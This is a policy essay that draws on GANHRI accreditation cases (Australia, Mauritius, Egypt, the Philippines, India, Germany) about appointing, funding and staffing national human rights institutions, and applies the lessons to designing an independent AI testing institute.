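The committee assesses appointments against General Observation 1.8, whose 2018 text appears in the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's *1-08. 국가인권기구 내 의사결정기구 구성원 선출 및 임명* (2018). Selectors must advertise vacancies widely, seek candidates from many parts of society, and consult broadly at every stage. They must judge applicants on merit, using objective criteria published beforehand. The people they select serve as individuals rather than as delegates of the organisations they came from.

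The committee also wants an independent and credible body to control the process. It does not object to a president, minister or parliament making the final appointment, but it worries about the earlier stages, because a minister who chooses from a shortlist of qualified people can do much less harm than one who draws up the list.

The committee expects open selection practices to be formally required. Armenia's human rights defender reported that vacancies were advertised in practice and that civil society took part in the selection, but GANHRI (2019) objected that no law or binding guideline required this. In South Korea, where several bodies put forward members, GANHRI (2021) asked for a single independent selection committee.

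Many institutions with A status fail this test. Guatemala's Congress elects the ombudsman from three candidates proposed by its own human rights committee, and the public has four days to object to the shortlist. Liberia's president chooses commissioners from a list drawn up by a committee of experts whose membership the law does not specify. GANHRI criticised both procedures in October 2023 but recommended A status for both institutions. A status is therefore poor evidence that an institution's leaders won an open competition.

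### The test for tenure

The Paris Principles require a fixed term, and the committee also prefers a limit of one reappointment. A commissioner who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

Only serious and clearly defined failings should justify dismissing leaders before their term ends. In its comments on Mexico's commission, GANHRI (2022) limited the grounds to conduct that damages a member's capacity to do the job. Where appropriate, an independent body should decide whether a ground applies, and the appointing authority should never be able to dismiss a member at its own discretion. Chile's rules mentioned "manifest and inexcusable negligence", and GANHRI (2020) asked for a definition. Without one, a government could call almost any controversial decision negligent.

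### Australia: exceptions to an open process

Australia's governor-general appoints human rights commissioners on the government's advice. Before 2022, government policy already called for advertisements, detailed criteria and assessment by a panel, but the attorney-general could skip these steps if a post needed filling urgently, or if an eminent person was available and a selection process would have "little value". According to GANHRI (2022), the government used the first exception for the Disability Discrimination Commissioner in 2019 and the second for the Human Rights Commissioner in 2021. The second exception is circular, because a minister who has not advertised the post cannot know that nobody better would have applied.

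The committee had objected to such appointments in 2016, but GANHRI's *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation* (2016) still recommended renewing Australia's accreditation. In March 2022 the committee deferred its decision on the next renewal for 18 months. The attorney-general had by then promised in writing to advertise future posts, but the committee did not consider the promise sufficient. The Australian Human Rights Commission acknowledged that three appointments in ten years had not met the requirements. The committee also had doubts about the commission's mandate, its funding and the lack of any limit on reappointments, but *Australian Human Rights Commission*, a Parliament of Australia briefing for its members, described appointments as the most significant concern.

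A newly elected government introduced a bill that July. Its attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, argued that the threat to the commission's grade had obvious implications for Australia's reputation. Julian Leeser said that the Coalition, which had been in government during the 2019 and 2021 appointments, did not oppose the bill.

Australia's *Australian Human Rights Commission Legislation Amendment (Selection and Appointment) Act 2022* requires the minister to be satisfied that a new commissioner is qualified, that the selection was based on merit, and that the post was publicly advertised. The Act makes no exceptions for urgent appointments or eminent candidates, and it limits a commissioner's total time in a post to seven years. In October 2023, the committee found that the Act and new guidelines together met its concerns, and it recommended that Australia's commission keep its A status.

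The Act still leaves the minister with much control. It does not require an independent panel or public consultation, and the minister decides whether the process was good enough. Reappointments need no competition. A minister could appoint someone for three years and then decide whether they had earned another four, which would give the appointee a reason to please the minister. Limits on reappointment are meant to reduce that incentive. The guidelines may fill some of these gaps, but a government can change guidelines more easily than an Act.

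Because the government also changed, it is hard to say how much of the reform was due to the deferral. The Asia Pacific Forum, the regional network of human rights institutions, reports a similar sequence in Thailand. The committee deferred its decision on the Thai commission in December 2020, the appointment process then became more transparent, and the commission rose from B to A status in 2022.

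### Mauritius: five members dismissed by letter

Mauritius changed its government in November 2024. On 13 June 2025, six weeks after the chairperson of the national human rights commission resigned, the Secretary of the Presidency sent a letter dismissing five of the commission's six members. Former members told the accreditation committee that they had received no reasons and no disciplinary hearing, although the commission's founding law required a hearing.

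The president then swore in a new chairperson and five members. The chairperson, Satyajit Boolell, had been the country's director of public prosecutions for almost fourteen years, according to allAfrica's *Swearing-in Ceremony of New Chairperson and Members*. The members included a barrister, a clinical psychologist and Michel Vieillesse, who had belonged to the commission since 2018. Their qualifications are respectable but do not show that the selection was open. An outside submission to the committee alleged political interference in the appointments and said Boolell was reportedly the brother of a Cabinet minister.

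When the committee asked for an explanation, the commission denied political interference. It cited legal provisions that allowed dismissal, but did not confirm that the dismissals had followed due process. By then the dismissed members' replacements were running the commission, so they had an interest in defending the dismissals. In October 2025 GANHRI opened a special review, citing concerns about security of tenure and perceived independence.

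The committee recommended in April 2026 that the commission keep its A status. By then the commission had explained more fully that the president had acted under section 113 of the constitution, which allows appointments to be terminated after a general election, and not under the dismissal clause in the commission's own law. The commission had also drawn up a code of conduct with criteria for dismissal and sent the government proposed amendments to its founding law. These would create an independent selection panel, exempt members from section 113, and require the Chief Justice to hold a hearing before any dismissal. The government had guaranteed in writing that it would consider the amendments.

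On this basis, GANHRI concluded that "no further review of the institution is required at this time". It encouraged the commission to keep pressing for a clear selection process and safeguards against premature dismissal. The committee did not say the dismissals had been fair, and it left the allegation about the chairperson's brother unresolved. It seems to have given the commission credit for trying to fix a law that only parliament could change.

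The committee's 2026 decision on Mauritius is hard to reconcile with its 2022 decision on Australia. In 2022 it refused to rely on an attorney-general's written promise to advertise every future post, but in 2026 it accepted a promise only to consider some proposals. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the committee has to finish a special review within 18 months and the Mauritian commission faces another review in 2027. But the committee did not give timing as a reason, and it may simply have been more lenient.

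In August 2026 Mauritius's attorney-general, Gavin Glover, announced a bill, due by the end of the year, under which a member could be removed only on the Chief Justice's recommendation, after a disciplinary hearing. Le Mauricien's *Inscrire la NHRC dans la Constitution de Maurice* quotes him comparing a watchdog that changes with each election to "a weathervane". That is a fair description of what had happened under his own government. In October the Mauritian delegation told the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that reforms were still under consideration, according to allAfrica's *Droits humains* (2026).

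Glover also suggested writing the commission into the constitution, so that no ordinary majority could weaken it. That would help only if the new text also overrode section 113. The commission's founding law already required a hearing before dismissal, but the president avoided it by using a general power elsewhere in the law.

### Germany: a good board from a closed process

Several bodies choose the trustees of the German Institute for Human Rights, including the institute's general assembly, the Bundestag and representatives of civil society. In March 2022 GANHRI warned that each could follow a different procedure, and that the Bundestag's procedure did not allow for advertising vacancies. It recommended that all of them use one consistent, merit-based process.

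In October 2023, the committee accepted that the existing board was pluralistic but repeated that advertising vacancies would bring in more candidates. The institute had written to the president of the Bundestag and to its human rights committee to remind them of the requirement, and hoped to raise it again when parliament revised its rules of procedure. GANHRI encouraged the institute to continue these efforts, and the institute kept its A status.

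A parliament with several parties can produce a varied board by bargaining, since each party wants people it trusts. But that variety depends on the balance of power, and a dominant party could use the same procedure to fill the seats with its supporters. The committee was right to object, even though the current board was sound and there is no sign that the failure to advertise seats has done any damage so far.

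The institute's directors serve four-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely, and GANHRI has repeatedly asked for a limit of one reappointment. Unlimited renewal may matter more than the advertisements, because the directors run the institute from day to day.

### Which safeguard fails first

Open competition is probably the first safeguard to fail. Governments and parliaments can skip it without a crisis and often without bad intentions. Nobody loses a job when a minister fails to advertise a post, and the people who would have applied may never learn of the vacancy. The committee criticised Australia's closed appointments in 2016 but did not issue a deferral until 2022. In Mauritius, by contrast, former members complained to the committee's secretariat within about a month of their dismissal.

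Three cases are too few to establish a general order, especially since reviewers may never hear of quiet pressure on a commissioner to resign. But a closed appointment can make a later dismissal easier, because the next government can plausibly treat the members as its predecessor's people and replace them.

A government or parliament can also leave a post empty. Argentina has had no ombudsman since 2009, and in August 2015 a parliamentary commission put the longest-serving member of staff in charge. After several deferrals, the accreditation committee asked GANHRI's Bureau how long an institution in this position could keep its grade. The Bureau answered that the institution could keep it "without specific time limit" if it continued to press for an appointment and otherwise complied with the Principles. This was fair to the staff, who could not appoint their own head, but it also took pressure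 off parliament to fill the post.

### Should elected governments choose?

Voters can remove a government that appoints badly, but not a selection panel. Panels may also favour people like themselves, and a director who owes nothing to ministers may pursue a programme that nobody voted for. On this view, an elected government should choose who runs public bodies, and a new government should not have to work with its predecessor's appointees.

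This argument is strong for bodies that carry out government policy. If a minister has promised to build more housing, the head of the housing agency should want to build it. But part of an oversight body's job is to report when the government is wrong. Voters need reliable information to judge the government's record, and they are less likely to get it from someone the government chose for loyalty and can dismiss at will.

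Elected politicians also keep more power under the committee's standards than the objection implies. Ministers and parliaments can still make the final choice, parliament writes the criteria into law, and most human rights institutions can only make recommendations, which governments can reject. The objection is stronger if an oversight body can issue orders. An AI institute that could block the release of a model would need closer supervision by parliament and the courts, but letting a minister dismiss its director would still be a poor way to provide it.

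### Appointing the director of an AI institute

The law should put a small independent panel in charge of the search. Parliament could choose some of the panel's members with support from more than one party, and the national science academy and the senior judiciary could choose the rest. The panel should exclude serving officials of the sponsoring ministry and anyone who works for an AI company or owns shares in one. It would publish its criteria, advertise the post at home and abroad, invite comments on the shortlist, and send the minister two or three names.

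The central clause might read: "The minister shall appoint the director from the panel's list, or return the list once with published reasons." It should have no exceptions for urgent cases or eminent candidates, since an acting director can cover a vacancy and eminent people can apply like anyone else. To avoid Argentina's problem, the law should also set a deadline, perhaps sixty days, after which the panel's first choice takes office. This goes further than the committee's standards, but without it a minister who dislikes every name can delay the appointment indefinitely.

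A non-renewable term of about six years would be better than the Australian arrangement. The director would never have to ask a minister for more time, and the term would outlast most governments. The director's technical knowledge of AI may go out of date in six years, but that is easier to fix than a lost reputation for independence, because the institute can hire new specialists every year.

### Finding candidates when the experts have worked for AI companies

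Many of the people who know most about advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it. Excluding them all would conflict with the aim of finding as many good candidates as possible and leave the institute with less understanding of how developers work, but admitting them without conditions would risk putting a company's ally in charge.

The requirement that members serve as individuals suggests that a continuing tie to the industry should disqualify a candidate, but a past job there should not. Before taking office, a new director should resign from their company instead of taking leave, and give up any shares, options or deferred pay whose value depends on its success. The director should also stay out of decisions about a former employer for a fixed period, perhaps two years. The deputy would take those decisions, so the director and deputy should not come from the same company.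 The body would still need wider rules on staff moving to and from companies.

The panel can also enlarge the pool of applicants by asking only for what the job requires. If the criteria demand experience of training the most advanced models, almost every qualified applicant will come from a few companies. A director needs enough technical knowledge to question the specialists, and experience of running investigations and standing up to powerful organisations. People can gain that experience in aviation safety, medicines regulation, public auditing or the courts. A chief scientist, chosen through an equally open process, could supply the deeper technical knowledge.

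The panel can also look for candidates in universities, cybersecurity agencies and AI institutes in other countries. Some posts will require a security clearance that foreigners cannot easily get, so the advertisement should say which ones. The panel should publish how many applicants and shortlisted candidates came from industry, so that parliament can ask for an explanation if the shortlist contains only former employees of AI companies.

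### Removing the director

The law should allow a director to be dismissed only for serious misconduct, lasting incapacity, or concealing or refusing to give up a financial interest in an AI company. It should define each ground and state that disagreement with government policy, an unwelcome finding or a change of government is not one of them. The minister could bring a case, but a judge or an independent tribunal should hear it and publish the decision. If the allegation is serious enough to justify suspending the director, the deputy should take over for a limited period, so that the post does not stay empty for years because of an unproven charge.

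The Mauritian case shows why these protections must also override general powers of dismissal in other laws. If the general power is in the constitution, an ordinary statute may be unable to override it, so drafters should check this before relying on an override clause. In the United States, the law on a president's power to remove officials may limit how far Congress can protect a director from removal.

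Directors of AI institutes will often need a security clearance, so a government could force a director out by withdrawing the clearance, without ever starting a dismissal. The tribunal should review any withdrawal, in private if necessary, and decide whether the evidence supports it. "Endangering national security" should not be a separate ground for dismissal unless the law defines it narrowly, for example as deliberately disclosing classified information. Otherwise a government could interpret it as loosely as Chile's "inexcusable negligence" and use it against a director who reported a dangerous flaw in a system bought by the armed forces.

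Ministers could also abolish the director's post in a reorganisation, or merge the institute with another body and advertise a new job. The law should let the director serve out their term in any successor body that takes over the institute's main functions.

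## Who should pay, and who should control the spending?

Secure tenure protects the head of an oversight body, but the body also needs money for staff, offices and investigations. A government can weaken the body by underfunding it, or by funding it generously but controlling how and when it spends the money.

Northern Ireland's human rights commission was so short of money that in 2021 it reported suspending some operations and stopping planned recruitment, which left it 20% below what it considered its minimum capacity. It also faced proposed cuts of another 5% a year until 2025, according to GANHRI's *SCA Recommendation for Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission* (2021). In South Korea, the problem was control. The finance minister may withhold money already in the human rights commission's budget, according to GANHRI's *SCA Recommendation for National Human Rights Commission of Korea*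 (2021). The power exists to keep the state's accounts in balance, but a minister could also use it against a troublesome commission after the budget debate, when few people are watching.

### What the committee requires

Under General Observation 1.10, as it appears in the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's *1-10. 국가인권기구의 충분한 자금조달*, the government should give the institution its own budget line and release the money regularly, so that late payments do not disrupt its work or drive staff away. The institution alone decides how to divide the budget, but it must account for its spending as other independent state agencies do. The Asia Pacific Forum recommends paying the budget as a general grant. A grant tied to particular projects would let the ministry choose the projects.

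The committee lists minimum items that a budget should cover, such as premises that the public can reach, and pay comparable to that of civil servants doing similar work in other independent bodies. It has no formula for a sufficient total. A state that gives an institution more duties should also give it more money. Two laws of late 2022 made Belgium's institute responsible for supporting whistle-blowers, and a few months later GANHRI told the institute to seek the funds to carry out its mandate. Morocco had earlier raised its council's budget when it gave the council three new roles.

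The state must also pay for the institution's core work. Outside money should not be an institution's core funding, according to GANHRI's *SCA Recommendation for Iraqi High Commission for Human Rights* (2021), though the committee accepts rare exceptions, particularly in countries emerging from conflict. Donors may pay for extra projects but may not set the institution's priorities, though it is hard to check whether they do. GANHRI's *SCA Recommendation for the Danish Institute for Human Rights* (2018) records that in 2018 the institute reported $18.4 million for international work and $4.6 million for work at home, and that its project funders included the foreign ministry and development agencies. An institution that depends on project money can be formally independent and still plan its year around what funders will pay for.

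A shortage of money can delay an accreditation grade. According to the UK government's *NIHRC Review*, funding was one reason the committee deferred its decision on Northern Ireland's commission in late 2021. The commission then asked for a review, and the government agreed.

### Egypt: permission to accept foreign money

Egypt's National Council for Human Rights needs parliament's approval to accept a grant or donation from a foreign body. In May 2018 the accreditation committee told the council to seek repeal of this requirement, as GANHRI's *SCA Recommendation for Egypt* (2018) records. The council answered that it had a cordial relationship with parliament, which had never refused a grant, including one from the European Union. At a later review the council told GANHRI that parliament approved grants immediately on request, but the committee repeated its objection.

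The council had a point, since an approval that always comes at once is only a small burden. But the number of refusals is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because a council that expects a refusal will probably not apply. Jordan's centre needs approval from the Council of Ministers to accept foreign money and said it had never had to ask, according to GANHRI's *SCA Recommendation for National Centre for Human Rights of Jordan* (2022). That could mean that the rule is harmless or that the centre avoids foreign money.

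The committee also applies its standard more widely than the wording suggests. General Observation 1.10 rules out requiring state approval only in "specific and rare circumstances", when foreign donors support an institution that its own state cannot yet fund. The committee left out this limit in its comments on Egypt and Jordan. A government could reasonably reply that it has an interest in knowing which foreign bodies finance its public institutions. Requiring institutions to disclose this funding would meet that concern without giving the government a veto.

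Egypt seemed about to adopt this solution in October 2025. NCHR's *Egypt Advances Legislative Reforms to Strengthen the Independence and Mandate* (2025), a statement by the council, described draft amendments that would replace parliament's approval with notification to a ministry. That month the committee acknowledged the draft and, according to GANHRI, urged the council to keep pressing for its passage "in its present form". The council kept its A status, a decision that MENA Rights Group and other organisations dispute.

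By August 2026 the bill before the House of Representatives again required the House's approval for foreign grants, according to فيتو's *بينها موافقة النواب، شروط حاسمة لتلقي التمويل بتعديل قانون القومي لحقوق الإنسان* (2026), an Egyptian news report. فيتو's *شروط تعيين رئيس ونائب المجلس القومي لحقوق الإنسان في مشروع القانون الجديد* (2026) reported that the House's human rights committee approved the bill in early September. As in Mauritius, the accreditation committee had given an institution credit for a reform that only parliament could complete.

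### The Philippines: a budget of 1,000 pesos

In 2017 the Philippine Commission on Human Rights was criticising the killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. At a hearing in August, House Speaker Pantaleon Alvarez asked the commission's chair, Chito Gascon, "Who pays your salary? The state, right?" On 12 September the House of Representatives, where Duterte's allies had a large majority, voted 119 to 32 to cut the commission's proposed budget for the following year from 678 million pesos to 1,000 pesos. That was about $20, as DW's *Philippines cuts rights body budget to $20* (2017) reported.

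Gascon's term ran until May 2022, and only impeachment could remove him. According to Rappler, another commissioner said Speaker Alvarez had told her the budget would probably rise if Gascon stepped down. Alvarez told Rappler he had not asked for the resignation in exchange for money. If the commissioner's account is right, Alvarez was using the budget to get around Gascon's security of tenure. Gascon refused to resign, saying that doing so would leave the institution "forever at the mercy of politics".

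Eight days after the vote, the Speaker agreed to restore the funding. Gascon had appealed to House leaders together with the heads of two other agencies whose budgets the House had also cut to 1,000 pesos, according to GMA News' *House restores budget for CHR, ERC, NCIP*. Those involved gave different reasons for the reversal. Gascon credited the public outcry (Domingo 2017, *Gascon*). Karlo Nograles, who chaired the appropriations committee, said that Gascon had promised to investigate crimes by private individuals as well as abuses by the state. Another congressman, Edcel Lagman, denied that Gascon had promised this and called the story a "face-saving alibi".

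The Senate probably mattered too. Its finance committee had approved the full 678 million pesos the day before the House vote. Senator Kiko Pangilinan then threatened to block the whole national budget, which would have left the previous year's budget in force, according to GMA News' *Kiko vows to restore CHR funding*. The cut the Speaker gave up therefore had little chance of becoming law.

The House restored only part of the commission's budget, approving 508 million of the 623 million pesos proposed in new appropriations, nearly a fifth less, according to GMA News' *House won't restore CHR's proposed budget in full, Nograles says*. Nograles told the commission to "prove your sincerity" and offered to discuss an increase for 2019 once the House had seen results. The Senate's version was again higher, according to Elemia's *Unlike in House, Senate adds P156M to CHR budget for 2018*. The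 smaller cut may have been a more effective threat than a budget of 1,000 pesos, which would have closed the commission and caused an outcry. It would have kept the commission open, and the offer of more money would have given it a reason to please the House.

Having its own budget made the commission easy to single out, but it also meant the House had to make the cut in a public vote. If the commission had been a unit in a ministry, the minister could have moved its money elsewhere without a vote.

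At its 2023 review, the commission told GANHRI that its budget allocation had been inconsistent, but that it had still fulfilled its mandate and had received more than a billion pesos for that year. The committee recommended that the commission keep seeking an adequate budget, and backed a proposed charter that would give the commission more control over its finances. The committee did not mention the 2017 vote in its comments on funding, and the commission kept its A status.

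### Four ways to pay for an AI institute

The human rights cases mainly concern annual budgets and donations, so any comparison with multi-year settlements and industry levies must rely more on reasoning about incentives.

With an *annual appropriation*, the legislature votes on the institute's budget every year. This gives the government that drafts the budget and the majority that passes it leverage over the institute, even if they never make a threat. A director who is about to criticise a system the army has bought may decide to wait until after the vote if it is six weeks away. Companies can also lobby legislators to cut the budget. The advantage is that elected politicians regularly check whether the institute is worth its cost, and can quickly give it more money when testing becomes more expensive.

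A *multi-year settlement* fixes the budget for, say, five years. The finance ministry has leverage at renewal, but in most years the institute can publish without worrying about the next vote. The main danger is a bad forecast. If the cost of testing doubles in the second year, the institute must ask for a supplement, and the ministry regains its leverage. The settlement should therefore include a formula that raises the budget with the number of models to be tested. A later parliament could usually override the formula, but would have to do so openly.

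A *levy on developers* makes companies pay for the testing that their products make necessary. If they pay a fee for each test, they become the institute's customers, and an institute that cannot compel access loses income whenever a company declines testing. A levy is safer if a statute sets the rate and the tax authority collects the money, because a company then owes the same amount whatever the institute finds. Even then, a handful of companies would pay most of the levy. One of them could cause a budget shortfall by moving its business abroad, and all of them would lobby whenever the rate came up for review. A levy on revenue would also give the institute a financial interest in the industry's growth. The government can avoid most of these problems by paying the levy into the treasury and funding the institute through a separate multi-year settlement.

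*Donations and free computing* give companies the most direct leverage. A donor can let its support lapse without winning a vote or publishing reasons. If the institute runs its tests on the donor's machines, the donor may also learn what it is testing and when. Computing is expensive, so donations could help an institute with a small budget run more tests. But the committee's objection to state approval of gifts does not apply well to AI. The objection was meant to protect human rights institutions from governments that might block outside help, whereas an AI institute's most likely donors are the companies it tests. The law should forbid gifts from those companies, even if a minister approves.

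Buying computing from a neutral supplier may be difficult, since the largest cloud companies also build advanced models or own stakes in developers that do. An ordinary contract with a long notice period would still be much safer than a gift, especially if the institute has more than one supplier. The cost of running the model under test is different, because a developer that covers it is paying for its own inspection. The law can require developers to pay this cost and let the institute decide how much it needs to use the model.

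A multi-year settlement from the treasury, with or without a levy to finance it, seems the best of the four options. The government keeps some leverage over the oversight body but has fewer occasions to use it, and companies have no direct leverage.

### What a cut would do to testing

A hypothetical institute has a budget of $40 million a year. It spends $24 million on 120 staff, $6 million on secure premises and other fixed costs, and $10 million on computing. A cloud company donates computing worth another $10 million. Every year the institute runs a basic set of standard tasks on 12 new models, which costs $500,000 of computing per model. It also examines seven of them in depth, at $2 million each. In these longer tests, the model repeatedly tries to break into a simulated company network, and specialists spend weeks looking for ways around its safeguards.

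The legislature then cuts the budget by a fifth, or $8 million. The institute cannot reduce its fixed costs quickly, and saving the money on salaries would mean dismissing 40 specialists who might never come back. It therefore buys less computing and gives priority to the basic tests:

| Situation | Computing available | Basic tests | In-depth tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget and free computing | $20 million | 12 | 7 |
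| Budget cut by a fifth | $12 million | 12 | 3 |
| Free computing withdrawn | $10 million | 12 | 2 |
| Both | $2 million | 4 | 0 |

The budget cut alone eliminates more than half of the in-depth tests. It also raises the donor's share of the institute's computing from half to five-sixths, so the government unintentionally gives the company more leverage. If the donor then withdraws after an unwelcome report, the institute can only give four models a basic test. It could still publish four good results, and readers might not realise that nobody had tried the longer attacks. The institute should publish a list of the tests it lacked the computing to run.

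The law should give the institute its own budget line, let it decide how to spend the money, and bar ministers from withholding any of it. Any cut of more than, say, 5% should need a separate recorded vote, so that legislators cannot hide it in a larger budget. The institute should also be allowed to carry over unspent money from year to year, though finance ministries often resist this. With a reserve of $10 million, the institute in the example could replace the donated computing for a year while it looked for another supplier.

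## Who should sit on the board and do the investigating?

An oversight body with a secure director and an adequate budget can still depend on the government for its staff. By law, India's government supplies the police officers who investigate complaints for the national human rights commission, including complaints against the police. This was one of the accreditation committee's main reasons for recommending in March 2025 that the commission be downgraded. The committee has standards on who may sit on an institution's board, which members may vote, and which staff the institution may borrow from other employers.

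### What pluralism is for

The committee has practical reasons for wanting the social groups listed in the Paris Principles to be represented. According to GANHRI's *Ensuring Pluralism of the NHRI* (2018), the text of General Observation 1.7, a diverse board and staff can better understand the human rights problems of their society, and citizens find the institution more accessible. The committee looks particularly at gender, ethnicity and minority status.

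The first benefit is knowledge. A commissioner who uses a wheelchair will probably notice problems at a polling station that colleagues miss. Trust matters just as much, because an institution that relies on complaints learns little if people are afraid to complain. A woman who has been abused by guards may not want to describe the abuse to an office staffed almost entirely by men.

A pluralist board is also harder for one group to control. Members who share a profession often share friends, habits and career hopes, so pressure that works on one may work on most. Ghana allowed only lawyers to become commissioners or deputy commissioners. In 2019 the committee warned that this might unduly restrict diversity, according to the Asia Pacific Forum.

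A varied group offers less protection if one side can outvote the rest. The panel that recommends India's commissioners includes the prime minister, the home minister, two presiding officers of parliament and two opposition leaders. The commission told GANHRI that the panel brought together diverse political perspectives. But both opposition leaders dissented when the panel chose a new chairperson in December 2024. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, they complained that the panel had relied on its "numerical majority" and ignored the balance of region, caste, community and religion. They had just lost the vote, so they weren't neutral, but the opposition is guaranteed only two of the six seats.

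### Officials and politicians on the board

The Paris Principles restrict government departments to an advisory role, and the committee has extended that restriction to members of parliament. GANHRI's *Political Representatives on NHRIs* (2018), the text of General Observation 1.9, says that neither group should belong to the decision-making body and expresses particular concern about members of the ruling party.

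If a country includes them anyway, the law should make clear that they only advise. They should hold posts relevant to the institution's work and should not outnumber the other members. The institution's rules should keep them from influencing decisions improperly, for instance by excluding them from final deliberations. The committee suggests a separate advisory committee as another way to keep in touch with ministries.

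The German Institute for Human Rights had two members of parliament with voting rights on its board of trustees. The institute argued that their votes strengthened its democratic legitimacy, but GANHRI repeated that politicians should not take part in decisions. The institute's argument has some force, since voters elect parliament but not the other trustees. But parliament already gives the institute legitimacy by passing the law that governs it and responding to its reports, so members of parliament do not need to vote on which ministry the institute examines next.

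Taking away government representatives' votes may not be enough to keep a board independent. At one commission, state representatives made up nearly half of the members. It had removed political representatives' voting rights after earlier criticism, but GANHRI remained concerned about their number. Another commission admitted that it had many government representatives, and GANHRI noted that its rules did not exclude them from deliberations. The other members know that an official without a vote can still tell a minister who argued for an investigation.

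### Borrowed staff

A seconded official works for the institution but keeps a job in the public service. The home ministry may decide the official's next promotion, so even an honest secondee has a reason to avoid offending it. GANHRI said in its comments on Bolivia's ombudsman that staff should generally not be seconded from the public service. The Bolivian office had the legal power to select its own staff, but the objection to borrowing a large share of them still applied.

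The committee has also objected to secondees who don't investigate. In Mauritius, 70% of the commission's administrative and financial staff were on secondment, including its Secretary, and GANHRI said that such arrangements call an institution's independence into question. At another commission only about one employee in six was a secondee, but four of them held senior posts, and GANHRI still asked the commission to seek full power to hire its own staff. The committee evidently cares about rank as well as numbers. A seconded chief administrator may decide who works on an investigation, and so could influence it much more than a seconded accountant could.

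The committee accepts that some posts call for the skills of public servants, and an institution may hire them. It objects to their having a continuing tie to government and to outside control of hiring. Recruitment must be open to everyone and based on merit, and GANHRI insists that the choice be "at the sole discretion of the NHRI". In Mongolia, where a public service council selects the commission's staff, GANHRI repeated that the commission should have the legal power to select them itself.

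### India: police officers investigating the police

Section 11 of India's Protection of Human Rights Act requires the central government to provide the commission with a police officer ranked Director General or above, and with any other officers it needs to work efficiently. The investigators' independence matters a great deal because Indian police kill many people. Joshi reports that Justice Bhuyan cited the commission's figure of 192 "encounter" deaths in 2025, which are killings by police in what officers usually describe as armed confrontations.

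In 2024 the commission defended its investigators to GANHRI. It said that the body that recruits India's senior public servants had appointed them, that the commission alone chose which officers to take, and that they worked under its direction. It also said it had investigated and sanctioned 792 police officers and ordered compensation for victims. A year later it added that it took only officers with exceptional records and that their experience helped it analyse forensic evidence. According to GANHRI, it called the committee's worry about their impartiality "unfounded and unjustified but also far from reality".

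Some of this is persuasive. A former detective can often spot a rewritten station diary or a staged crime scene that a lawyer might miss. But we can't judge whether the figure of 792 shows impartiality without knowing how many complaints the officers dismissed, over what period, and what the sanctions were. A joint statement by eleven organisations, Amnesty International's *GANHRI Bureau must uphold SCA’s downgrade recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025), says that the commission rarely goes beyond recommending compensation, has recommended disciplinary action in only a handful of cases, and has never recommended prosecution. These organisations were campaigning for the downgrade, but their account is hard to reconcile with the commission's unless "sanctioned" includes many cases in which the state paid compensation and the officer kept the job.

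In 2025 the commission also offered two reforms. It had drafted a Regulation 47, which would let it choose investigators who were not police officers, and had proposed a similar rule to the government, which approved it "in principle". It expected both to receive legislative approval. The committee did not formally consider the texts because they arrived after its deadline, but it said they would not have been enough, because police officers could still have conducted investigations alongside civilians and section 11 would still have required the government to supply the officers. The committee asked the commission to seek an amendment to the Act and to end the government's power to second police as investigators.

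The committee judged the structure, as in Iraq, and did not identify an investigation that a police officer had distorted. The case for judging the structure is stronger here because the harm can occur before an investigation begins. The committee worried about victims' access to justice as well as the investigators' impartiality. Someone who has been tortured at a police station may decide not to complain if another police officer will take the statement, however fair that officer is, and records of completed cases don't show how many people made that decision.

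The commission could have kept much of the expertise without the secondments by advertising for retired officers and putting them in teams with the forensic specialists, lawyers and human rights investigators whom Human Rights Watch and its partners recommended. But in October 2026, Front Line Defenders and its partners reported that section 11 had still not been amended and that, according to the commission's website, its investigation division consisted only of police officers.

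### India: civil servants at the top, and few women

Section 11 also requires the government to provide a senior civil servant as the commission's Secretary General, who runs it from day to day. The commission told GANHRI in 2024 that it chose this person from a government list, kept full control over their work, and needed their knowledge of administration. In 2025 it told GANHRI that it needed an officer of the highest civil service rank because it has to demand reports from central and state governments.

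Rank probably does get letters answered in a hierarchical bureaucracy, but the commission's chairperson is a former Supreme Court judge, whose letters should also carry some weight. A legal deadline for replies would help whoever signed the letters. The committee recognised that the Secretary General appointed in June 2023 had already retired from the civil service, which weakens the tie to the government. It still wanted the commission to recruit for the post itself, because the law allowed the government to send a serving official next time.

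The problem may extend beyond one post. According to Amnesty International and its partners, every previous Secretary General came from the civil service, and the current one had worked in the prime minister's office. They also reported that civil servants held key positions in the investigation, law, research, training and administration divisions. A commission staffed this way has plenty of administrative knowledge but few people who have seen the government from outside.

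The committee also found too little diversity among members and staff. The commission told GANHRI that 246 of its 339 employees were men. Of the six posts for standing commissioners, two were vacant and only one was held by a woman. Including the heads of other national commissions, who are also members, three of its 11 commissioners were women.

The commission could point to progress, since 31 of its last 43 recruits were women. If all of these recruits were still employed, the appointments had raised women's share of the staff from only about 21% to 27%. The committee acknowledged the commission's efforts but noted that it could not tell how many women held senior positions. It was right to raise this, because recruiting women to junior posts increases their share of the staff much faster than their share of decision-making roles.

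The committee had figures for gender, but in 2024 it had also been concerned about the representation of religious and ethnic minorities. Amnesty International and its partners say that Dalits (people from the castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy), indigenous peoples, religious minorities and people with disabilities are severely under-represented. They also say that one commissioner's post had been vacant for more than 4,000 days, or about eleven years. A shortage of suitable candidates is unlikely to explain such a long vacancy.

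The commission's chairperson has suggested that the Paris Principles concentrate on "cosmetic" features of an institution. The criticism would be fair if a commission could satisfy the committee just by changing the proportions on its staff list, since a woman or a Dalit commissioner may be as reluctant to criticise the government as anyone else. But having police officers investigate complaints against the police is not a cosmetic matter, because it affects what victims are willing to report.

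### Staff on loan to an AI institute

An AI institute could defend its secondees as the Indian commission did, by saying that they were the best people available, that it had picked them itself, and that they answered to its director. Even if all of this were true, their old employer could still control their next job. The risk to the institute's independence depends on who lends the secondees and what they do.

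Secondees from *ministries* are the easiest case, because keeping them away from their own ministry's projects would remove most of the conflict of interest. An official from the health ministry could help design tests of the medical advice that chatbots give, but should not assess a system that the ministry has bought or that its minister has promised to introduce in every hospital.

*Intelligence agencies* are harder to do without, because they know how skilled attackers work and some of what they know is classified. But an agency that breaks into foreign networks may want to use a weakness that the institute thinks it should report to the developer. The institute's director may not have the right to know what staff on loan from the agency tell it. Agency staff could brief the testers and suggest attacks to try, but a permanent employee of the institute with security clearance should lead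 the work, and nobody on loan should decide what the institute publishes.

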